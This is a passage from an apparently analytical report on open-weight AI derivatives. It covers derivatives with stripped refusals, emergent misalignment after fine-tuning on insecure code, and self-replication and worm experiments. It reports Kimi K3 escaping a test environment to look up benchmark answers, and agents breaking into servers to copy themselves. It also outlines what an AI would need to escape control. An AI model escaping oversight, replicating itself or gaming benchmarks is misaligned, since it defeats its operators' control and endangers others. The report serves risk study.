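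Downloads are concentrated in a few models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01 per cent of the total, received 49.6 per cent of all downloads. People also build on relatively few base models. According to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tuned versions. Lambert and Brand (2026) focus their tracking of open language model adoption on about 1,500 models that they regard as the foundation for the rest.

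Most downloads are also of very small models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date. Models of that size are typically used to search, tag and sort documents, and none could plausibly escape human control. The figure understates how much people use large models, because automated software tests repeatedly download small ones. Among the ten most popular models in each size class, the median model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion.

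### One family, four totals

Alibaba's Qwen models have more derivatives than any other family, but the published totals vary greatly with the definition used. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported far more models tagged "Qwen" than Qwen derivatives. Constellation Research quotes a newer count from Hugging Face's August report, and Fortune (2026) published Alibaba's own figure the same month.

| Total for Qwen | Date | What it covers |
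|---|---|---|
| More than 113,000 | March 2026 | Derivatives, as Hugging Face counts them |
| More than 200,000 | March 2026 | All models tagged "Qwen" |
| 151,448 | August 2026 | Derivatives, in Hugging Face's later report |
| More than 300,000 | August 2026 | Derivatives, according to Alibaba |

Alibaba has a commercial interest in reporting a large number, but it may also know of derivatives that are not on Hugging Face. Even the lower August figure is far higher than Google's 82,506 and Meta's roughly 58,000.

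According to the same August report, 180 to 210 new repositories of Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. If each took one person a working day to test, this family alone would need between 250 and 300 full-time testers. Alibaba could not supervise all of these derivatives. Doing so may not be necessary, though, because many are probably compressed copies or experiments that nobody else will ever run.

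### Derivatives with reduced safeguards

Some people modify models specifically to make them refuse less. Researchers have tried to count these modified models in three studies, each using a different method.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and model cards on Hugging Face for words that people use to advertise models with weakened safeguards. The search found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025, about 0.4 per cent of the models on the site. Some of these probably don't belong, because the search terms included "role-play", which need not imply weaker safeguards. But the 20 models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 per cent for unmodified models.

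Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, say the biggest barrier to studying these models is finding them at scale. They started with a small set of known examples and trained a program to recognise others from how models are related to one another. This gave them about 11,000 in total.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, contains the most recent count. The company's researchers searched in English, Chinese and Japanese, added everything published by 15 prolific accounts, and had a language model sort the 17,727 candidates. The language model rejected 30 per cent, which left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, but nobody checked its decisions against human judgment. About two-thirds of the repositories (8,164) were compressed copies, which are the same models in more convenient formats. The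 rest were 3,471 original modifications, 547 merges and 178 datasets. The number of new original modifications rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

All three totals are of the same order of magnitude, and the 10a Labs total is about 0.5 per cent of the repositories that Wu and colleagues counted at almost the same time. The share among chatbots must be higher, because most of the site's small classifiers and image tools never had any refusals to remove.

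Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of reduced-safeguard models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model. Twenty accounts supplied 86 per cent of these downloads. Longpre and colleagues, using a stricter method, counted 2.2 billion downloads across the whole site, so reduced-safeguard models probably account for a few per cent of the total at most.

On GitHub, 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on these models. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. The researchers classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking, and the rest as ambiguous. These findings are stronger evidence about misuse than about loss of control, and the code's presence on GitHub doesn't mean that anyone runs it.

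The size of the models also bears on the argument about loss of control. The largest group in the 10a Labs data, 41 per cent, had 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop. Very capable models with reduced safeguards must therefore be much rarer than the totals suggest.

People also switch base models readily. At the start of 2024, 1 per cent of new reduced-safeguard repositories had a Chinese base model. By the second quarter of 2025 it was 55 per cent, and it has stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes the increase to availability, because Qwen has become so widely used, and sees no particular preference for Chinese models. If so, withholding a developer's next model might only lead these people to use a competitor's.

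These searches would all miss derivatives that lost some of their safeguards by accident, because their makers would have no reason to advertise the loss and might not know about it. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause such losses, so the number of models with weakened safeguards is larger than any of the three totals, though nobody knows by how much.

### The first eight days of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.AI published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model on 25 August 2026. *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian technology company noze, reports that by 2 September the main model, with 753 billion weights, had 94,403 downloads, and a smaller version called Flash, with 321 billion weights, had 441,348.

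By then, other people had published at least eight compressed versions of the two models. The most popular had 74,544 downloads, nearly as many as the main model. At four bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 377 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of nearly five Nvidia H100 chips, compared with more than nine at one byte per weight.

noze mentions no retrained versions. Somebody may have made one in that week without noze noticing, but the difference is what one would expect. Compression is a largely mechanical calculation, whereas retraining a model of this size takes suitable examples, much more memory and some idea of what the new model is for. The example is good evidence of how fast a developer loses the power to withdraw a model. By the eighth day, taking down the official page would have left working copies under other people's names. It isn't evidence that the model's behaviour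 had begun to change.

GLM-5.3 had been downloaded 94,403 times after a week, but it had fewer operators than that. Hardly anyone owns a machine that can run the full model, and Sokhansanj points out that someone who uses a fresh cloud machine each time downloads the model again for each run.

### What the counts leave out

These studies don't count our clinic's version of the model, because the clinic never uploaded it. Companies that fine-tune models on customer records or internal documents also have good reason to keep their versions private, so private derivatives could easily outnumber public ones. The studies also mostly leave out models shared on other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

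Family trees depend on what uploaders declare. If an uploader doesn't tag the base model, the derivative looks like a new base model. 10a Labs could not identify the base model for about 6 per cent of its entries, mostly repackaged copies with custom names. Laufer and colleagues treat different sizes of the same model as separate families, even when one company made them together, because the company publishes each size as a base model.

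Download counts can overstate or understate use. Repeated and automatic downloads inflate them, but a cloud company can download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers. Longpre and colleagues call downloads a proxy for use at best. Hugging Face cites research estimating that active engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so many of the derivatives in a cumulative total are probably no longer in use.

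WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, notes that it is even harder to find out what people do with the models they keep. Casper and colleagues list tracking the spread, use and effects of these models among the field's unsolved problems, partly because nobody can work out where to intervene without such tracking.

The most important missing fact for loss of control is whether a derivative runs as an agent. A repository doesn't show this, since one person can use a downloaded file to summarise letters and another can use the same file to run a company's computers. The survey of exposed Ollama machines is more informative here than any count of repositories, because it found that nearly half of the machines had models set up to use tools. The AI Wire also reports that coding agents are becoming a direct source of traffic to Hugging Face. This suggests that some agents now fetch models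 themselves, but it doesn't show what happens to the models next.

### What the numbers mean for oversight

The premise that other people make many derivatives is clearly true. It is less clear that these derivatives differ much from the model the developer tested, since a large share are compressed copies and most of the fine-tuned ones are only one declared step from the model at the top of their family tree. Still, in 2025 there were already 191,072 declared fine-tuned models, far more than any developer, regulator or volunteer group could examine.

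The 200 most popular models account for half of all downloads, so monitoring them is a good way to protect most users. The operators of Hugging Face can also act against a large distributor. They have since removed the account that made 11 per cent of the compressed reduced-safeguard copies in the 10a Labs data, although 10a Labs reports that copies of those models survive elsewhere. But monitoring popular models is a poor way to find the least careful operator, who is the concern in the argument about loss of control. That person may be running a model with 12 downloads, or a private one that was never on the site.

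We also can't infer how likely loss of control is from the totals, because Hugging Face would hold the same 2.7 million repositories whether every derivative stopped when its operator told it to or a few had begun to resist. The total isn't an estimate of *N*, the number of capable deployments, because it includes thousands of tiny classifiers and abandoned experiments. Evidence of loss of control would have to come from the behavior of running systems, such as a derivative that kept running after its operator and the owner of the hardware had both tried to stop it.

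## Whether a model's safety survives modification

Premise 3 is that some derivatives lack the original model's safeguards or acquire aims that its developer did not intend. If all derivatives kept the original's good behaviour, their number would matter much less. There is plenty of evidence that some lack the safeguards, but the evidence that some acquire unintended aims comes almost entirely from laboratory experiments.

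### Refusals and aims

A model's refusals protect other people from whoever is using it. Removing those refusals mainly raises the risk of misuse rather than loss of control, because the model still does what its user tells it to.

Loss of control depends more on whether a model's aims stay within what its operator intended. "Aims" here means what a system's behaviour tends towards, and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. If the clinic asks an agent to free up space on a server, the agent keeps to the clinic's intent by deleting old temporary files, but exceeds it by deleting the backups or giving itself an administrator's password to finish sooner.

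A model can have either property without the other. The fraudster's model refuses nothing and obeys perfectly. Another model might refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still exceed its permissions whenever a task is difficult. The two overlap when someone asks a model to undermine human control, as the maker of ChaosGPT did, because refusing would stop the attempt at the start.

Anyone who has a model's weights and wants to remove its refusals can do so quickly and cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges. It is less obvious what happens to a model's safety when a new operator modifies it without trying to make it less safe.

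### Damage from ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning doesn't reward a model for keeping behaviors that the new examples don't exercise. The clinic's transcripts contain no requests for explosives, so training doesn't test whether the model still refuses them, and the weights that produce refusals can change along with the others.

The average effect seems modest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in models that use all their weights for every word. But some safeguards are much more fragile. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. Fine-tuning the protected models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the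 dangerous subject, quickly disabled the protection.

One explanation is that later training mostly covers up what a model learned earlier. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and seldom changes them. Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning, so further fine-tuning can disturb the wrapper and expose the abilities underneath.

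Other modifications can also impair safety, including merging, pruning and even quantisation, according to Casper and colleagues. A compressed copy may therefore not behave exactly like the original.

These findings all concern lost refusals or the return of suppressed knowledge. If a model that writes notes for doctors loses its refusals, the doctors will still ask it for notes and it will still write them. To connect fine-tuning to loss of control, we would need evidence that it can change what a model tries to do.

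### Training on bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known evidence of this kind in 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to coding, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Some of its other answers contained violent advice.

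Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task made it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They also found it in other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

To test whether the bad code was to blame or any fine-tuning would have done the same, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on secure code. It did not become misaligned. The 20 per cent figure needs more caution because, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out, it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

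Even 6 per cent is surprising, because nothing in the training examples mentioned enslaving anyone. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own badly written code might test only whether the model could program, and miss the change. However, an alarming answer to a philosophical question doesn't show how the model would act. A model that writes about AI ruling humans may only be continuing a kind of text that the training made more likely, and the experiment did not test what it would do with tools.

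Researchers disagree about the cause, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes several competing explanations. Some researchers think the bad examples strengthen a villainous persona that the model learned from its original training data. Others point to the intent that the examples imply, since someone who hands over insecure code without a warning looks malicious. Still others point to properties of the training process itself. Each group has used different models and data, so their results can't settle which explanation is right.

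### How often open models react this way

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then tried it on 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained each model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, and did everything twice with different random seeds. They then had the models finish 240 sentences with neutral openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished that sentence with "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

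Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 fully aligned. Only two of the 12 models did significantly worse in both runs after training on insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points below its secure-code version, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points below. Three other models did significantly worse in only one run.

The two models that reacted consistently were among the largest, and Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant correlation with size (*r* = 0.67). If the pattern is real, it is reassuring about most derivatives, which are far smaller, but worrying for the few capable enough to matter for loss of control. However, only three of the 12 models had more than 200 billion weights, and two of those were versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, so this is limited evidence for a threshold at that size.

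The rate of emergent misalignment also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42 per cent after training on harmful medical data. The medical result is more relevant to our clinic, though notes with occasional mistakes are very different from a dataset of bad advice. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment.

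Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson's (2025) work on open-weight models, in which the rate of misalignment stayed well below 1 per cent, though this was about ten times the rate in the unmodified models. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did produce misalignment, but small features of the data strongly influenced it. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent cure came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

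It seems that fine-tuning on bad examples can change a model's behaviour broadly but often doesn't, and that nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. Occasional failures are enough to support the premise, because it refers only to "some derivatives". These failures would matter much more if they turned out to affect what agents do as well as what chatbots write.

### What a careful operator can do

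Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model at intervals during training and found that the misalignment appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when it was still no more misaligned than its control. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill.

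This is encouraging for careful operators, but they have to know to save intermediate copies of the model and test each one on questions unrelated to the task, ideally against a control trained on better data. The clinic would probably check only the notes, and Dickson's least careful operator wouldn't check anything.

Some remedies also hide the problem without removing it. Inoculation prompting, which alters the training data to discourage the model from generalising the bad behaviour, reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that three remedies developers use in practice all reduced the misalignment, but that the remaining misalignment appeared only in certain contexts, some of them harmless. A derivative treated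 this way could pass an ordinary test and still misbehave when a user supplied one of those contexts.

### The same problem in closed models

The original experiment used a closed model, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. But the company that runs the fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, test the new model and withdraw it.

But the provider has to notice the problem first. Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem for fine-tuning services. Accidentally harmful data may also be hard to spot, since thousands of mediocre programs look much like any other company's code.

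Closed models also give the customer fewer ways to prevent the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they couldn't choose the best point to stop training. They slowed the training instead, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Several more precise remedies require access to the weights, because they work on a model's internal activity or track how its weights change. An expert who wants to repair a modified model may therefore be able to do so more thoroughly if its weights are open.

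### Leaving dangerous material out

The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on the people who modify it to preserve its safeguards, so the safeguards need to be hard to remove. *Tamper resistance* is how well a model's safety properties withstand later changes to its weights. Most methods for improving it are applied to a finished model, and they have a poor record. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best of them withstand at most a few hundred steps of further training when independent testers try to undo them. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

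The main alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute rates data curation and audits in which testers have full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the institute carried out the most detailed public test of data curation.

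The researchers wanted a model that knew little about subjects relevant to biological weapons. Their filter searched each document for terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then review the rest and return the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the review and discarded every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training, including a good deal of harmless biology.

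The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The filtered models did no worse on general tests. On questions about dangerous biology that didn't list answer options, they did no better than chance. They still showed substantial resistance to learning the missing material after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had defeated circuit breaking, didn't restore the knowledge.

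The experiment has important limits. The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. The tests measured factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous expertise, but someone who knows the facts may still be unable to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They suggest that getting good training data may be the real obstacle, since the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

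A filtered model can also use information it is given, even if it never learned that information in training. When the researchers put a relevant scientific summary in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Circuit breaking made the models less able to do this, but none of the defences held when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. An agent with a search engine can look up what its training left out, so filtering protects less against agents than against models working from memory.

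Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering had little effect in one experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that it has worked better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. They can't say exactly why, partly because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

### Does removing knowledge change a model's aims?

Filtering training data probably does little to stop people from modifying a model to behave badly. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models that other researchers trained on data filtered to remove toxic writing and similar material. These models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned some of them and found that the filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small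 number of documents, but fails for behavioural tendencies, which don't depend on such knowledge.

This is a hypothesis, but it fits what we know about agents. The agent that deletes the clinic's backups only has to put finishing the task ahead of limits that nobody spelled out. No particular set of documents teaches that, so a model that has never read about pathogens could delete the backups as easily as one that has.

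Filtering could still reduce the risk of loss of control by weakening a model's abilities. An agent that can't break into other computers has fewer ways to escape its operator's control, whatever its goals. Filtering out material on hacking might therefore help, though filtering out biology doesn't help much.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Kimi website describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at breaking into software as training went on, though nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage, where the model learns by attempting tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

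Moonshot then measured the difference. In its own test, the model receives the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint, and has up to three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
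|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model was far better at hacking than K3. Without the removal, its score would have been 57.2 percentage points above K3's. The removal cut that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer can't easily remove one and keep the other. Moonshot also started from K3, so the new model kept anything K3 had already learned about security.

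Moonshot compared two versions that it had trained itself, so the comparison doesn't show how tamper-resistant the result is. Someone with the weights and suitable data might restore the missing skill. How much time and money that would take matters more for an open-weight model than the difference between 81 and 90.5 per cent.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a sensible way to think about marginal risk, because a hacker gains less from an open model if better closed ones are available. But an open model carries more risk than an equally skilled closed one, because the closed model's provider can cut a hacker off. The standard also allows more dangerous open models as closed ones improve.

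K3 also illustrates the difference between skills and aims. In August, according to Constantin, it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Less training in hacking might make such an escape harder, but there is no obvious reason it would make a model less likely to attempt one.

### What tests of derivatives would need to cover

Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported deliberately fine-tuning it to be harmful as a test before release. Such tests are better at finding dangerous skills than at predicting accidental changes in behaviour, which depend on data that the developer will never see.

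Somebody therefore has to test the derivatives themselves, and the EMERGE benchmark, built by Domingues and colleagues, is a good example of how to do part of this. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning on 3,202 questions and tasks covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility towards humans. It leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, so that a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. It also measures whether the model has simply become less competent, and records refusals separately. Domingues and colleagues found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, which a single score would hide.

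The separate refusal figures matter because a refusal counts as good behaviour in four of the eight categories, such as dangerous content, so a model that had merely stopped refusing would look worse in all four. A rise in deception is better evidence that something other than refusals has changed.

Even so, EMERGE tests only what models write. To learn about loss of control, testers would have to run the derivative as an agent, give it tools and a difficult task in a sealed environment, and see whether it stays within its permissions and stops when told to. They would also have to vary the context to catch misbehaviour that appears only in some settings.

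Nobody could test every derivative this thoroughly. With ten answers per item, EMERGE requires up to about 32,000 answers from each model, or roughly 6 billion for the 191,072 fine-tuned models that Laufer and colleagues counted in 2025. Casper and colleagues list testing at this scale as an open problem, made harder by the variety of designs and the constant arrival of new models.

Cheaper screening could help testers decide what to test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein describe another method, which checks, without prompting the model, whether fine-tuning has pushed the weights in a direction associated with misalignment. Researchers have tried this method only on models with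 up to 7 billion weights. If it works on larger ones, a site such as Hugging Face could scan new uploads automatically and reserve the expensive agent tests for suspicious models, though it could not scan private derivatives such as the clinic's.

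## Whether an unsupervised derivative could stay out of human reach

A derivative with no refusals, odd aims and a careless operator can do only limited harm if somebody can stop it by closing a program. The argument about loss of control therefore depends on premise 5, that some derivatives are capable enough to keep running when people try to stop them. In October 2026 Sourbut still regarded full escape as hypothetical, but researchers have tested most of the steps to escape individually and several in sequence, partly with open-weight models that run on a single chip.

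### What a system would need

To keep running without anyone's consent, an AI system would need a copy of its weights and computers powerful enough to run them. It would have to pay for those computers or break into somebody else's. It would also have to work for days or weeks without a person correcting its mistakes, and survive when owners, cloud companies and police tried to stop it. Anyone can unplug a single machine, so survival probably requires copies in several places.

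| Need | Agent built on a closed model | Agent built on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It must steal them from the developer | It can download them from a public website |
| Computers | It must find its own once it leaves the developer's servers | It must find its own once it leaves its operator's machine |
| Money or stolen access | It needs one or the other to get those computers | The same |
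| Long-running competence | It may have the strongest model in existence | Its model is usually some months behind |
| Surviving attempts to stop it | The developer can cut off every copy that uses its service | No provider can cut it off, but the owner of the hardware can |

An agent running on a private derivative couldn't download that model from a public website, but it might not have to copy all of it. If the maker used low-rank adaptation, the agent could download the public base model and copy only the small set of weight changes.

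Published weights could also help an agent built on a closed model. Such an agent can't easily copy its own weights, but it could set up an open-weight model elsewhere and give that model its instructions. An Alignment Forum post, *personality self replicators*, describes agents such as OpenClaw that consist of a few text files and whatever language model reads them. The files are trivial to copy, though the copies rely more on outside resources. The post compares the likely harm from these agents to that of computer viruses and doesn't present them as a likely existential threat. A copy that switched from a company's service to an open-weight model would be out of that company's reach, though it might behave quite differently even with the same instructions.

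### Tests before 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR, a research group that tests AI models, with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. It analyzed what such agents might do, and other groups ran the experiments.

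At Fudan University in Shanghai, Pan and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, could copy itself onto a computer they had given it direct access to. According to Air and colleagues, it succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts. The test showed that a fairly small model could install itself on a machine that was already open to it, but not that it could gain access to one on its own.

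The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) covered more of the problem, but with separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new computers and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks with ten attempts at each task. The researchers prepared each task for it, so the model never had to carry out the whole sequence.

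Both features of the scoring make the model look more capable than it is. If attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7 per cent chance of success on each one has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, but a real agent might alert somebody with its first failure. A model that completes each of five steps 80 per cent of the time completes all five in a row only 33 per cent of the time.

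Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated how well each supported its conclusions. They called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the Fudan tests and RepliBench gave opposing results. The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. They also note that the most realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see whether it survives.

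### What 2026 has added

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, told an agent to break into a particular server and install a working copy of itself there. They had planted one easy weakness in the server, left out the usual defences, stored login details where a break-in would expose them and provided suitable chips. The agent had to find the weakness, obtain the login details, transfer the weights and get the copy running without help.

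Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights and ran on one chip, did this in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47. It refused in another 77, which lowered its success rate over all runs to 7 per cent, but a derivative that didn't refuse would not have that limitation. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, each time starting a copy that attacked the next. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

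In some runs the agent, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. This is a small but direct example of what publication makes possible, since a closed model's weights are not available to download. Air and colleagues saw it most often with Claude Opus 4.6, which could not copy its own weights and installed Qwen's instead.

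Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips, whereas they gave their agents the target's name.

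Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm on a larger network and for longer. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Theirs used an open-weight model, small enough to run on one chip, to choose how to attack each machine. The researchers wrote an elaborate program to guide the model's decisions, built the isolated network of 33 machines, and planted common weaknesses in it. Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. Infected machines too weak to run the model sent their requests to stronger machines that the worm had already taken over.

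This is better evidence of endurance than a single break-in, though the machines were deliberately vulnerable. The researchers also chose to give the worm no way to hide, which a criminal would not do. Releasing such a worm would at first be ordinary misuse, but it could become a loss of human control if the person who released it could no longer recall it.

The most publicised result came in October, from two Anthropic researchers. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) reported that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, GLM-5.2 took over all eight machines on an isolated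 network in four of five runs, and seven in the other. But it installed a separate model with 8 billion weights on them.

Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) say that this isn't self-replication, because the controlling model ran elsewhere. They have a point, because if a large model directs the spread of small ones, finding and stopping the large one may end the spread. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that models with up to 30 billion weights can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they carry them out in sequence. They expect such models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

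In all these experiments, people told the model to spread. The evidence is mixed on whether a model would try on its own. Air and colleagues cite work by Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao (2025) in which more than half of the tested models attempted to copy themselves when they controlled a group of machines and came under operational pressure. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, though success rates for models asked to try rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

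### How far open models trail closed ones

Results for closed models roughly indicate what open-weight models will do later. The capability lag is the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

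The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
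| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |

In Air and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Four months after Opus 4.6 was released, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability when closed models improve quickly. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 57.2. The size of the gap also depends on the test. CAISI measured 75.3 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 89.6 for Mythos Preview on a well-known public set of programming problems, but 41.7 and 80.1 on an unpublished set. AISI cautions that the recent lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the April jump, and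 that hacking results don't measure other abilities. Both assessments predate Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so the lag may have changed since.

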